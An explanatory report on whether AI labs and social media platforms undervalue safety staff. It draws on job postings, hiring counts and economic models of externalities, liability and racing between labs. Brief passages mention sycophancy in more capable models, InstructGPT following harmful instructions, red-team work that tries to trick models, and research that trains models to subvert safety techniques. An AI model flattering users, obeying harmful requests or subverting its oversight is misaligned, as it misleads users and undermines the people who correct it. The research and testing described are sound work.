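# How AI labs hire, pay and cut safety staff compared with capabilities staff

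## The jobs being compared and what it would mean to undervalue them

Some staff at companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) do capabilities work, which makes models more able, faster or cheaper. It includes pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and much of the reinforcement learning that follows, in which training strengthens behaviour that earned a high score. Others do protective work, which means any job whose main purpose is to prevent harm from a company's product. On social media platforms, most protective work is called trust and safety, and it involves writing and enforcing the rules on how people may use the platform. AI labs tend to call their version safeguards, which means detecting and stopping misuse of a model. The labs also employ AI safety researchers, who study how to make models behave as intended and how to measure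 their dangers.

A public dispute over whether firms undervalue protective work began after large technology companies cut their trust-and-safety staff in 2022 and 2023. The dispute intensified when frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), began to dissolve or reorganise safety teams. Critics argue that market pressure leads firms to provide less protection than the public needs. Testing that claim requires some agreement on which jobs to compare and what would count as undervaluing them.

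### Who does what

Content moderators decide whether posts, pictures and videos break a platform's rules, and most of them do not work for the platform. *Trust & Safety New Associate* (2026), a job advertisement from the outsourcing company Accenture, offers a Persian speaker in Dublin a twelve-month contract with shifts at any hour of the day or week. The employee reviews, classifies and removes material according to an unnamed client's guidelines, and may see graphic, violent or sexual content. *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, reports that one moderator in Colombia, working for a subcontractor of Meta and of TikTok's owner ByteDance, described 700 to 1,000 cases a shift at 7 to 12 seconds each. Those figures add up to at most three hours and twenty minutes, so they cannot account for a whole shift, but they give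 an idea of how little time each decision gets.

*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa, nearly all of whom had handled Meta or TikTok content for outsourcing companies such as Teleperformance, Sama and Concentrix. About two thirds reported exposure to distressing material several times a day, and 55 percent had scores indicating moderate-to-severe or severe psychological distress. Recruitment was through moderators' online groups, which may have drawn in the worse affected. According to the paper, moderators working for Sama in Kenya also labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence that OpenAI needed for ChatGPT's safety screening. Moderators therefore make decisions about content and, increasingly, produce the data engineers use to build their automated replacement. Software will do roughly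 90 percent of Meta's content moderation by the end of 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online*.

A safeguards enforcement analyst at Anthropic, the AI lab that makes the Claude models, does related work. Anthropic lists the job, in *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026), under a department called "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)". The analyst reviews accounts and conversations that automatic detectors have flagged for possible malware or cyberattacks, decides what to do about them, and escalates difficult cases. Unlike the Dublin moderator, the analyst also tells engineers where the detectors went wrong and tells the policy team where the rules have gaps. For a second role, described in *Safeguards Analyst, Human Exploitation & Abuse*, Anthropic wants at least three years in trust and safety, content moderation,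 counter-exploitation work or a related field, plus the ability to query large datasets. This analyst designs the review system, works in it, and deals with outside hotlines and charities.

Alignment researchers run experiments on models and rarely deal with individual users. Sample projects in Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* include training language models to subvert the company's safety techniques, to test how robust those techniques are. Researchers also deliberately build models that misbehave, to study how such failures arise. They produce papers, testing tools, and assessments of new models before release.

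The pre-training engineer produces the base model that other teams then refine. Sample projects for Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* include spreading training jobs over thousands of specialised chips, preparing datasets, and comparing how efficiently different model designs use computing power. A sales engineer brings in customers. OpenAI's *Solutions Engineer, Digital Natives* in Paris builds demonstrations for prospective buyers, works out which uses would pay off for them, and advises on how to connect OpenAI's models to their systems.

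Safety language is a poor guide for sorting these jobs because companies use it for such different roles. Anthropic tells applicants for the pre-training job that they will help develop "safe, steerable, and trustworthy AI systems". OpenAI gives its sales engineer's team responsibility for "safe and effective deployment" and makes the engineer the "first line of defense" on customers' security questions, while Accenture calls its moderators "an important line of defense". A more useful test is whether someone would still have work to do if nobody could misuse the model and it never misbehaved. The pre-training engineer and the sales engineer would, but the analyst and most alignment researchers would not. Similarly, the moderator would have nothing to remove on a platform where nobody broke the rules.

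### Where safety and capabilities overlap

That test gives no clear answer for much of the work at AI labs. The best-known example is the training that turned language models into assistants. A model that has only been pre-trained continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a project by OpenAI's alignment team to change this. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, on those examples. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs, and the team trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to make the language model favor outputs that the second model scored highly.

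The result, InstructGPT, was safer and easier to sell. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT models made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. They produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respect, but this advantage disappeared without the request. The main training run for the largest version took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a bigger model.

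A firm with no interest in the welfare of strangers would still have paid to make InstructGPT better at following instructions, though not necessarily to protect people from harmful ones. InstructGPT usually followed instructions even where the outcome could be harmful, and when told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The size of an "alignment" team is therefore an uncertain measure of demand for protection, because some of the team's work improves the product and the firm would pay for it anyway.

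In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much of what labs call safety comes along with capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, based on a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked whether the models that ranked high on it also ranked high on well-known safety tests. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the two rankings were identical. The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, which tests how well answers match human preferences, and 81.2 percent for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It was around 30 percent for two tests of social bias. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, it was minus 66.8 percent, which means that more capable models tended to behave worse.

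These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may differ among current ones. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a test measures anything valuable. But the spread in correlations matters for demand, because some kinds of safety improved as models got bigger, whether or not anyone worked on them, while a firm that wanted progress on other kinds had to pay for it separately.

The same mixture appears in job postings. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* describes the team's aim as "safer, more capable base models". Its *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* requires no earlier experience in safety and expects close work with the capabilities teams. Anthropic's *Senior Research Scientist, Reward Models* seeks someone to improve the kind of preference-predicting model that InstructGPT relied on, and expects gains in "both model capabilities and safety".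 Accenture's *Trust and Safety Associate* (2026), a lower-paid job, combines ordinary moderation with attempts to trick language models into giving answers they should refuse. By main purpose, the two OpenAI jobs and the Accenture job count as protective. The reward-model job could go either way, and the total number of safety staff can change depending on how such jobs are classified.

The word "safety" also covers different kinds of work, so a company can truthfully report growth in "safety" staff while hiring only for abuse prevention, or only for long-term research. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) traces the term to a concern with the long-term control of machines as able as people, and notes that the *International AI Safety Report* now uses it more broadly, to include malicious use. The paper uses "security" more narrowly, to mean defending against adversaries. AI ethics researchers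 form another community, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds that the academic literature shows a division between them and safety researchers.

One kind of protection also can't simply replace another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques may raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. InstructGPT's obedience to harmful requests was a mild example. If the argument is right, a lab that hires more alignment researchers could also need more enforcement analysts.

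### Paid less, too few, or first to go

People who say that AI labs undervalue safety staff may mean that the labs pay them less than comparable colleagues, employ too few of them, or dismiss them first when money is short. Any one of these claims can be true without the others.

A claim about pay needs a fair comparison. An alignment researcher and a pre-training engineer have overlapping skills and often the same employer, so a gap between their salaries would be informative. The salary gap between a moderator in Nairobi and an engineer in San Francisco mostly reflects differences in training, country and employer. Even between close colleagues, part of a wage compensates for a job's risk, unpleasantness or lack of moral appeal (economists call this a compensating differential), so a researcher who believes in the work may accept less.

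Whether a firm has too few protective staff depends on how much harm the next one hired would prevent. That is harder to settle, because comparisons within the firm can't answer it. One safety researcher for every ten capabilities researchers might be plenty at a company with a harmless product and far too few at a company whose model can help someone make a weapon.

Cuts are the easiest to measure. If a company of 10,000 dismisses 1,000 people (10 percent) and its trust-and-safety department of 500 loses 100 (20 percent), the relative cut is 2, which is the protective share divided by the overall share. Anything above 1 means that protective staff were cut at a higher rate than the company as a whole. The ratio doesn't show why, since the company may care less about safety or may have moved the work to contractors or software. It also doesn't show whether the safety team was large enough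 to begin with, because a company can spare a team that was already too small.

A lab can pay its safety staff well and still employ too few of them. It might pay each of its ten safeguards analysts $300,000 a year, the same as engineers with similar experience. An eleventh analyst would prevent $1 million of harm a year, of which $200,000 would fall on the lab, in legal costs and lost customers, and $800,000 on people who have no dealings with it. The lab would be spending $300,000 to save $200,000, so it would stop at ten. Counting the harm prevented to everyone, though, the hire would be worth $700,000 more than it cost. Nobody on the team is underpaid, and raising their salaries would make the shortage worse, because each additional analyst would cost the lab more.

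### What wages and headcounts reveal

A firm's demand for a kind of worker is the number it would hire at each possible wage. Outsiders see at most one wage and one headcount at a time, and both also depend on supply, meaning how many people can do the job and want it. If pay for alignment researchers rises, labs may want more of them, or fewer people may be willing to do the work. If their number rises, labs may want more, or more committed graduates may have accepted low pay. Wage and headcount are much more informative together. A firm that hires more people at a higher wage must have increased its demand, because with unchanged demand the higher wage would have led it to hire fewer. If wage and headcount both fall, demand has shrunk. If they move in opposite directions, supply has shifted, and demand may or may not have. Because pay and staff are growing almost everywhere in the industry,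 changes in both for safety workers have to be measured relative to those for capabilities workers.

Wages and headcount reflect what the firm is willing to pay for, not what society needs, which depends on harm to everyone, including the people who bore the $800,000 in the example. News coverage tends to treat the two as the same. In July 2026, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent particular harms, from explosives to financial scams, with pay in the middle to upper $200,000s. It concluded that the company "is putting money behind its belief" in the dangers of AI. That is fair as a statement about demand, since Anthropic evidently wants these people and will pay to get them. The company also told Axios that it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety, but whether that is a lot depends on how many attempts at misuse get past them and how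 much damage those attempts do.

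## Why a firm might buy too little protection, and when it would not

Economic theory can help identify when a firm that cares only about profit would stop hiring too early. The lab in the earlier example stopped at ten analysts because most of the harm an eleventh would prevent fell on outsiders. Economists call costs and benefits to people outside the firm externalities.

### The share of the harm a firm pays for

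Suppose a company's product could cause an incident that does $1 billion of damage. With no protective staff, the chance of this in a given year is 10 percent. Each protective employee the company hires cuts the remaining risk by about 2 percent, so early hires reduce it by more than later ones. With n of these employees, the chance is 0.1·e^(−n/50). Each employee costs $0.5 million a year.

The expected harm is the chance of the incident multiplied by the damage. It starts at $100 million a year. The first employee removes about $2 million of it, and the fiftieth about $0.74 million. A firm that pays for all the damage wants to keep the sum of its staff costs and the expected harm as low as possible. In millions of dollars, that sum is:

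0.5n + 100·e^(−n/50)

Total cost, including harm, is lowest when one more employee costs as much as the harm they would prevent. With n employees, one more prevents 2·e^(−n/50) in harm and costs 0.5, so the firm stops hiring when 2·e^(−n/50) = 0.5. Then e^(−n/50) = 1/4, and n = 50·ln 4, or about 69.

If the firm pays only a share s of the damage, and the rest falls on people who never recover their losses, one more employee saves the firm 2s·e^(−n/50) million dollars. It therefore stops hiring at n = 50·ln(4s). A firm that bears half the damage hires about 35 people. A firm that bears a fifth hires nobody, because its first employee would save it $0.4 million and cost $0.5 million.

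| Share of damage the firm pays | Protective staff | Yearly chance of the incident | Staff cost | Expected harm to everyone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69 | 2.5% | $34.5m | $25.2m | $59.7m |
| Half | 35 | 5.0% | $17.5m | $49.7m | $67.2m |
| A fifth | 0 | 10% | $0 | $100m | $100m |

A firm that bears less than about a quarter of the damage hires nobody, and a firm not far above that point reacts strongly to small changes in its share. If its share drops from 50 to 40 percent, its team shrinks from 35 to 24, or by almost a third. The same proportional drop at a firm that bears all the damage, from 100 to 80 percent, shrinks the team from 69 to 58. Higher pay also reduces hiring. At $1 million per employee, the firm that bears all the damage would want only 35 people, and the firm that bears half would want none.

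The example assumes that the firm knows the risk, that staff are the only form of protection, and that rivals don't matter. No lab knows this precisely how much harm each extra safety hire would prevent. But the argument depends only on each extra hire preventing less harm than the one before, and on part of the harm falling on others.

Research on cybersecurity uses much the same calculation. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, concluded that a firm protecting a set of data, such as a customer list, should spend until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. For two broad families of risk curves, they proved that the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing. The curve in the example belongs to one of those families, and 69 employees cost 34.5 percent of the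 $100 million at stake, which is below that limit.

A protective budget far below the expected harm therefore does not prove neglect, and even a budget of zero can make sense. In one of Gordon and Loeb's illustrations, where a firm could lose $400,000, protection is worth buying only if an attack's chance of success is between roughly 10 and 70 percent. Below that range the data are already safe enough, and above it each dollar reduces the risk too little. A lab might likewise decide not to spend money on preventing a kind of misuse that its safeguards can hardly affect.

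The 37 percent cap holds only under certain assumptions, including that spending has no fixed costs and that risk falls smoothly as spending rises. A single $90 million system that removed a $100 million expected loss would not fit those assumptions, and it would be worth buying even though it costs 90 percent of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, the kind that worry many AI safety researchers most, and they count only losses to the firm itself. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) argues that because cyberattacks also hurt others, private firms may rationally invest less in security than would be best for society.

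### Firms that cannot pay for the damage

A law that makes firms pay for all the harm they cause solves the problem only if they have the money to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. Someone with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000 will act as if the liability were $30,000, because a court can't collect more. Shavell proved that under strict liability, where injurers pay however careful they were, those with very low assets take no care, and that above some level of assets, care rises with assets.

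In the hiring example, a firm with assets of $500 million behaves as if it bore half of the $1 billion, and hires 35 people. A firm with $250 million or less hires nobody, although the law holds it responsible for the full amount.

A negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if it took less than proper care, gives the firm a stronger reason to hire enough people. Suppose that courts treat 69 employees as proper care and that the firm has $400 million. Under strict liability, it would hire 24 people for $12 million and expect to pay about $25 million in damages, for a total of $37 million. Under negligence, it would hire 69 people, because that costs $34.5 million and frees it from paying damages. But courts would have to know what proper care is, which is difficult for a technology as new as AI.

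Compulsory insurance may help or hurt. Shavell found that if insurers can see how careful a client is and set the premium accordingly, the client takes the right amount of care. If they can't, a fully insured client has no reason to be careful. His example is an electric utility whose insurer can't tell how well it trains its nuclear plant operators. An insurer could count a lab's safety staff fairly easily, but it would struggle to judge how good they were or whether managers listened to them.

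Shavell's model leaves out reputation and assumes that courts always trace harm to whoever caused it. Under those assumptions, a company gains nothing from reducing harm beyond what it can pay for. A start-up can reach that limit with a moderately serious incident. A very large company can pay for most incidents and so has reason to prevent them, but it has no such reason to reduce the part of a catastrophe that exceeds its wealth.

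### Races between labs

A lab might also cut corners on safety even if a disaster would hurt it as badly as anyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which all teams value at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

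In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety slightly gains a slightly better chance of winning. That gain is larger when the maximum capability is low, because a small lead then decides more races. In return, the team accepts more risk in the races it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when:

safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

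A team's safety level can't exceed 1, which means complete safety. With a maximum capability of 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent. If the enmity between the two teams falls by half, both choose complete safety.

If the two fully hostile teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because weak or closely matched teams then know they need to take risks. Adding teams can reduce the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak and reckless team is then unlikely to win.

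*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a choice closer to a staffing decision. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous if it arrives. Past a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

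In their model, more resources per firm can improve safety rather than reduce it when the market has few firms, because each can afford both safety and capabilities work. A firm that credibly commits to moving more cautiously can also lead its rivals to slow down. That gives a lab a selfish reason to keep a visible safety team, if rivals believe the team can delay a release.

Racing and externalities need different remedies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience for future gains, the danger a lab imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. Making a lab pay for all the harm it caused would address the danger to others, but the lab could still lose the prize by being careful. Racing is therefore likely to shift staff away from safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition gives firms reason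 to put most of their labour, human and artificial, into capabilities and fending off adversaries, which leaves less for safety research. It adds that a race shortens the time available for research on each generation of models.

These results depend on how the models describe the race. Labs gain less from cutting safety if careful labs are no slower, or if second place is worth nearly as much as first. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives complete safety when rivalry is mild enough. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* starts with a simple model in which two competitors with equal resources divide them between safety and capabilities and end up racing at the expense of safety. It attributes that result to unrealistic assumptions and builds a different model without some of them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises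 work by Fudenberg and Koh in which a low risk of disaster can sustain a perpetual race between two firms, while a high risk rules it out. Labs that took the danger seriously enough would slow down, although hidden capabilities would make the slowdown harder to sustain.

### Work that is hard to measure

A firm could want plenty of protection and still get too little because of how it rewards its employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered workers who divide their attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Such pay encourages teachers to teach the basic skills that tests cover, but they may then spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

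In their model, a bonus does more harm than good when two tasks compete for the same hours and the employer can't measure one that is essential. The best contract then pays only a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure the other task well and the worker doesn't mind an uncertain income. The model assumes that people like working up to a point and will divide that effort as the employer asks, so a fixed wage still gets work done.

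Managers at an AI lab can see when a model ships, how it scores on tests and how many customers pay for it, but not the attacks that a safeguard prevented. An engineer who gets a bonus for launching a feature and is also supposed to check it for misuse has a reason to check less. Outsourced moderation has a similar problem, because a contractor can count decisions per shift far more easily than it can judge whether they were right.

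Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution is to put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, so that the employer can offer strong incentives in the first and mostly fixed pay in the second. It may therefore be sensible for a firm to have a separate safety team with smaller bonuses than the product team, and the gap in bonuses doesn't show that the firm values safety less.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer understands that the unmeasured task matters and designs jobs accordingly. Their theory can therefore explain a shortage of protection only if there is a problem higher up. If investors reward executives for growth and never learn of near misses, for example, the executives are in the same position as the teachers and will tend to favour departments whose results investors can see.

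### Why a firm might pay for protection anyway

Harm to strangers can still cost a firm money if customers hear about it. In the hiring example, suppose courts make the firm pay a fifth of the damage, or $200 million, and the incident also drives away customers worth $600 million in profit. The firm now loses $800 million, so it hires 58 people. Without the loss of customers, it would have hired none. It might even hire too many. If the incident cost it $1.5 billion because customers moved to a rival, it would hire 90 people, more than the 69 that are best for society, because much of its loss would be the rival's gain. Reputation has this effect only if outsiders find out about the incident and can tell whose product was involved.

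On social media, protection is also part of what the platform sells. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, ranked users from 0 to 1 by how extreme their posts are. In their model, users benefit from both posting and reading but dislike posts more extreme than their own. Moderation therefore drives away the most extreme users and attracts milder ones, which is worthwhile for the platform only if users care more about reading than about posting.

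Suppose that reading is worth 0.3 to each user before accounting for unpleasant posts, and that posting is worth almost nothing. Under Liu and colleagues' formulas, an unmoderated platform keeps only the most extreme 37 percent of potential users, because their posts drive everyone else away. If the platform removes everyone above 0.77 on the extremeness scale, the remaining 77 percent are all willing to join. Moderation therefore roughly doubles the platform's audience, even if the platform has no concern for the public.

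A profit-seeking firm can provide too much protection. Liu and colleagues found that a platform funded by advertising is more likely to moderate content than one funded by subscriptions, because it mainly wants a large audience. When a subscription platform does moderate, it is stricter, because a more pleasant site also lets it charge more. Both are more likely to moderate than a planner who wants the best outcome for society, but when they do, the advertising platform is too lenient and the subscription platform is too strict.

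Better moderation technology always benefits a subscription platform, but it may shrink an advertising platform's audience. An advertising platform may therefore have little reason to hire engineers to improve its filters, even while its executives blame poor technology for the content that gets through. Such companies can still spend heavily on moderation. Liu and colleagues cite Facebook's 2019 plan to spend $3.7 billion on it, or 5 percent of its revenue.

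Advertisers have their own interest in moderation because unsafe posts next to an advertisement can damage a brand. Madio and Quinn modelled an advertising-funded platform that takes this risk into account. The platform tends to moderate too little when users and advertisers have similar preferences for unsafe content, and too much under other conditions. Pressure from advertisers therefore does not guarantee the right amount of protection, and it disappears if advertisers stop minding unsafe content.

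These models fit AI labs only loosely. In Liu and colleagues' model, the harm falls on the platform's readers, who can leave. Chatbot users mostly don't read what other users write, so one customer's misuse doesn't spoil the product for others, and the victim of a fraud committed with a chatbot may never have been a customer. A lab therefore has a stronger commercial reason to stop its model from insulting subscribers than to stop it from helping them deceive someone else.

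Safety work that improves the product gives a lab another reason to pay for it, as InstructGPT showed. If each protective employee in the hiring example also brings in $0.3 million a year, the net cost per employee falls to $0.2 million. Even the firm that bears only a fifth of the damage then hires 35 people. The best number for society also rises, from 69 to 115, so the firm still hires 80 too few.

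Some safety work makes the product worse. 苗 (2026), in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, says that such work lowers scores on some question-answering tests by more than ten points, and that alignment training can lower the accuracy of reasoning models by about 30 percent. The size of any loss depends on the model and the method, and the InstructGPT results showed an improvement on ordinary customer tasks. Where the loss is real, the firm bears it on top of the salaries of its protective employees, so it will hire fewer of them.

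### What each theory predicts

Most of these theories are about how much protection a firm buys, so their predictions for hiring and dismissals are firmer than those for pay. The table applies them to labs and platforms, in several cases going beyond what the original models cover.

| Theory | Job postings | Pay | Headcount | Layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm falls on outsiders | Few for harms to non-customers; more once the firm must pay for them | No gap for similar skills | Too small for the harm at stake | Deep cuts when outside pressure eases |
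| Races between labs | Protective share falls as rivals multiply or catch up | Capabilities pay pulls ahead | Safety grows more slowly than capabilities | Safety teams lose people to product work around launches |
| Firms that can't pay for the damage | Few at start-ups; few anywhere for catastrophic harms | No gap for similar skills | Rises with the firm's assets | Deepest at firms close to failure |
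| Hard-to-measure work | Separate safety jobs | More fixed pay, smaller bonuses | Separate teams | Hard-to-measure teams go first if executives answer for growth |
| Security spending | Concentrated where a hire reduces losses most | No gap for similar skills | Costs well below the expected loss | Follow a fall in the threat or cheaper protection |
| Customers and advertisers pay for safety | Rise after complaints or boycotts | Rises when many firms compete for staff | Grows with sales | No deeper than elsewhere, unless buyers stop caring |
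| Safety improves the product | Ask for safety and capabilities skills together | Close to capabilities pay | Alignment outgrows abuse prevention | Teams that improve the product survive |
| Revenue source decides moderation | More filter engineers at subscription platforms | No clear prediction | Depends on who pays the platform | Follow a change in how the platform earns money |

Pay is the weakest test of underinvestment, because a lab can pay its safety staff well and still employ too few, and some people accept less pay for work they consider morally important. The clearest prediction, from the race models, is that competition for capabilities researchers should raise their pay faster than that of safety staff. But this prediction fails if the same people can do both jobs, since labs would then have to raise both salaries together.

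Headcount is more informative when something outside the firm changes. If a new law or a lost lawsuit raises the share of harm a firm pays for, and nothing else changes, the externality argument predicts more protective hiring. A firm that hired nobody might not react until its share passed the threshold, and then hire quickly. If protection mainly follows what customers want, a change in the law should matter less than a boycott or the loss of a large client. Hiring after a public scandal can't distinguish between the two theories, because a scandal brings legal and customer pressure at once and both theories predict more hiring.

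The formula in the hiring example also gives a baseline for layoffs. It doesn't include the firm's revenue, so a bad year alone is no reason to cut protective staff while the possible damage stays the same. A firm following the formula would have a relative cut below 1 in a general round of layoffs. A figure above 1 suggests that the firm now expects to pay for less of the harm, that it is short of cash, or that software has become a cheaper way to prevent the harm. Harm to users and outsiders should rise after the cuts if the firm has simply stopped paying for protection, but not if software has effectively replaced the staff.

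## What job postings show about demand

AI labs rarely publish how many people work on each team, but they advertise many of their vacancies, so anyone can count the postings to see which kinds of workers a lab is looking for. Several people did so in 2026, mostly to guess at the labs' commercial plans. Few of them were mainly interested in safety, so the figures for safety jobs are patchier than those for sales jobs.

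### Openings at the frontier labs

The best-documented count is *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), published by the AI research organisation Epoch AI. It covers roles open in early March 2026 at leading labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, groups them by function, and compares OpenAI and Anthropic with a year earlier. Sales and related jobs had grown from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI, and were the largest category at both. Technical staff who help customers use the models, like the Paris solutions engineer described earlier, accounted for much of the rise. Their share grew from 5 to 11 percent at Anthropic and from 11 to 17 percent at OpenAI. Research made up 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

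The labs may have wanted more people outside sales even as sales took a larger share of their openings. Jobs outside sales fell from 83 to 69 percent of Anthropic's openings, but their number still rose if total openings grew by more than about 20 percent. For OpenAI, the total had to grow by more than about 14 percent. The two labs also had roughly the same number of research openings, although research was a larger share of Anthropic's. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip design were 3 percent of its total, which implies roughly 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. Anthropic had far fewer openings, so the 12 percent in research also comes to about 50.

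Denain and Hutcheson give no separate figure for safety, but Anthropic's job board allows a count for that company. A version of the board, *Join our team*, from about the same time lists 409 openings, of which 128, or 31 percent, are in sales, the same share that Epoch found. The Safeguards department has 14, including a policy manager for chemical weapons and several threat investigators. Another 20 in other departments have safety, safeguards, alignment, interpretability or "red team" in the title (a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses). Those 34, plus one each for research on honesty, model evaluations and AI security, make 37 safety openings, or 9 percent of the board.

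Later that spring, Anthropic's *Join our team* page listed about 436 openings. Openings in the Safeguards department had risen to 20, but protective openings as a whole, counted the same way, were still about 9 percent of the total. Sales openings had risen to about 155, or 36 percent.

These percentages depend heavily on which jobs are counted as safety jobs. In March, Anthropic's security and IT department, which mainly protects the company's own systems, had 27 openings. Including them would raise the safety share from 9 percent to 16 percent.

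*What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), an anonymous website, used software to sort 3,156 openings at 25 AI companies in May 2026. It found 48 openings in trust and safety at Anthropic and 18 in safety and alignment, together about 15 percent of the company's total. OpenAI had 58 in trust and safety, about 9 percent of its total, and 195 in sales. Google DeepMind had 6 in safety and alignment, also about 9 percent, and only one in sales, because Google's existing sales staff sell its models. The site attributes OpenAI's trust-and-safety openings to the requirements of government contracts and Anthropic's to those of selling to large companies. That explanation would fit the theory that customers pay for protection, but the count is not evidence for the theory, because a lab that feared lawsuits or worried about biological weapons could post the same openings.

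An earlier newsletter post, *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, used Anthropic's coding agent to classify openings at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind around the turn of 2025–26. Anthropic had the most safety openings. OpenAI's alignment team was not advertising any jobs, and the company's "safety" vacancies were for conventional security. The post counted 7 research openings at OpenAI, while Epoch's percentages imply about 50 two months later. OpenAI may have advertised many more research jobs in between, but it is at least as likely that the two analysts defined research differently.

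The most recent figures come from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. In late 2026 the board listed 39 safety, policy and security openings in total at Anthropic, and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It includes only roles that 80,000 Hours considers useful for reducing serious risks.

| Count | Date | Lab | Protective openings | Sales openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
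| Titles on Anthropic's job board | About March 2026 | Anthropic | 37 (9%) | 128 (31%) |
| Titles on Anthropic's job board | Later in spring 2026 | Anthropic | About 38 (9%) | About 155 (36%) |
| *What frontier AI labs are actually building* | May 2026 | Anthropic | 66 (15%) | 130 (30%) |
| *What frontier AI labs are actually building* | May 2026 | OpenAI | 58, trust and safety only (9%) | 195 (29%) |
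| *What frontier AI labs are actually building* | May 2026 | Google DeepMind | 6, safety and alignment only (9%) | 1 (1%) |
| Axios | July 2026 | Anthropic | 32, misuse only | Not counted |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | Anthropic | 39, including policy and security | Not counted |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | OpenAI | 28, including policy and security | Not counted |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | Google DeepMind | 28, including policy and security | Not counted |

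In the counts that cover both, OpenAI and Anthropic were advertising roughly two to four times as many sales jobs as protective ones. None of these counts goes back far enough to show whether the protective share has risen or fallen over the years. The race models predict that the share will fall as competition intensifies, but it was measured, at a steady 9 percent, over only a few weeks of one spring, which is too short a period to test the prediction.

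### Trust-and-safety postings since 2022

Older data on online platforms cover only a short period. The job site Indeed told NBC News that postings with "trust and safety" in the title fell 70 percent from January 2022 to January 2023, according to PYMNTS's *US Tech Layoffs Shrink 'Trust & Safety' Teams Endangering Compliance* (2023). The figure covers employers in all sectors, and the fall coincided with the large technology layoffs of that winter. ZipRecruiter, another job site, reported that technology companies' postings for "people safety", excluding cybersecurity, fell by about half between October and January.

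Technology hiring was falling in general, so the 70 percent drop in trust-and-safety postings should be compared with the drop in other technology jobs. Software developer postings on Indeed fell nearly 30 percent from December 2021 to October 2022, the largest decline of any profession (Fortune, 2022). About 70 of every 100 developer postings remained, compared with 30 of every 100 trust-and-safety postings, so the ratio of trust-and-safety to developer postings fell by more than half. The true gap may be smaller, because the developer figure stops three months earlier and misses part of the downturn.

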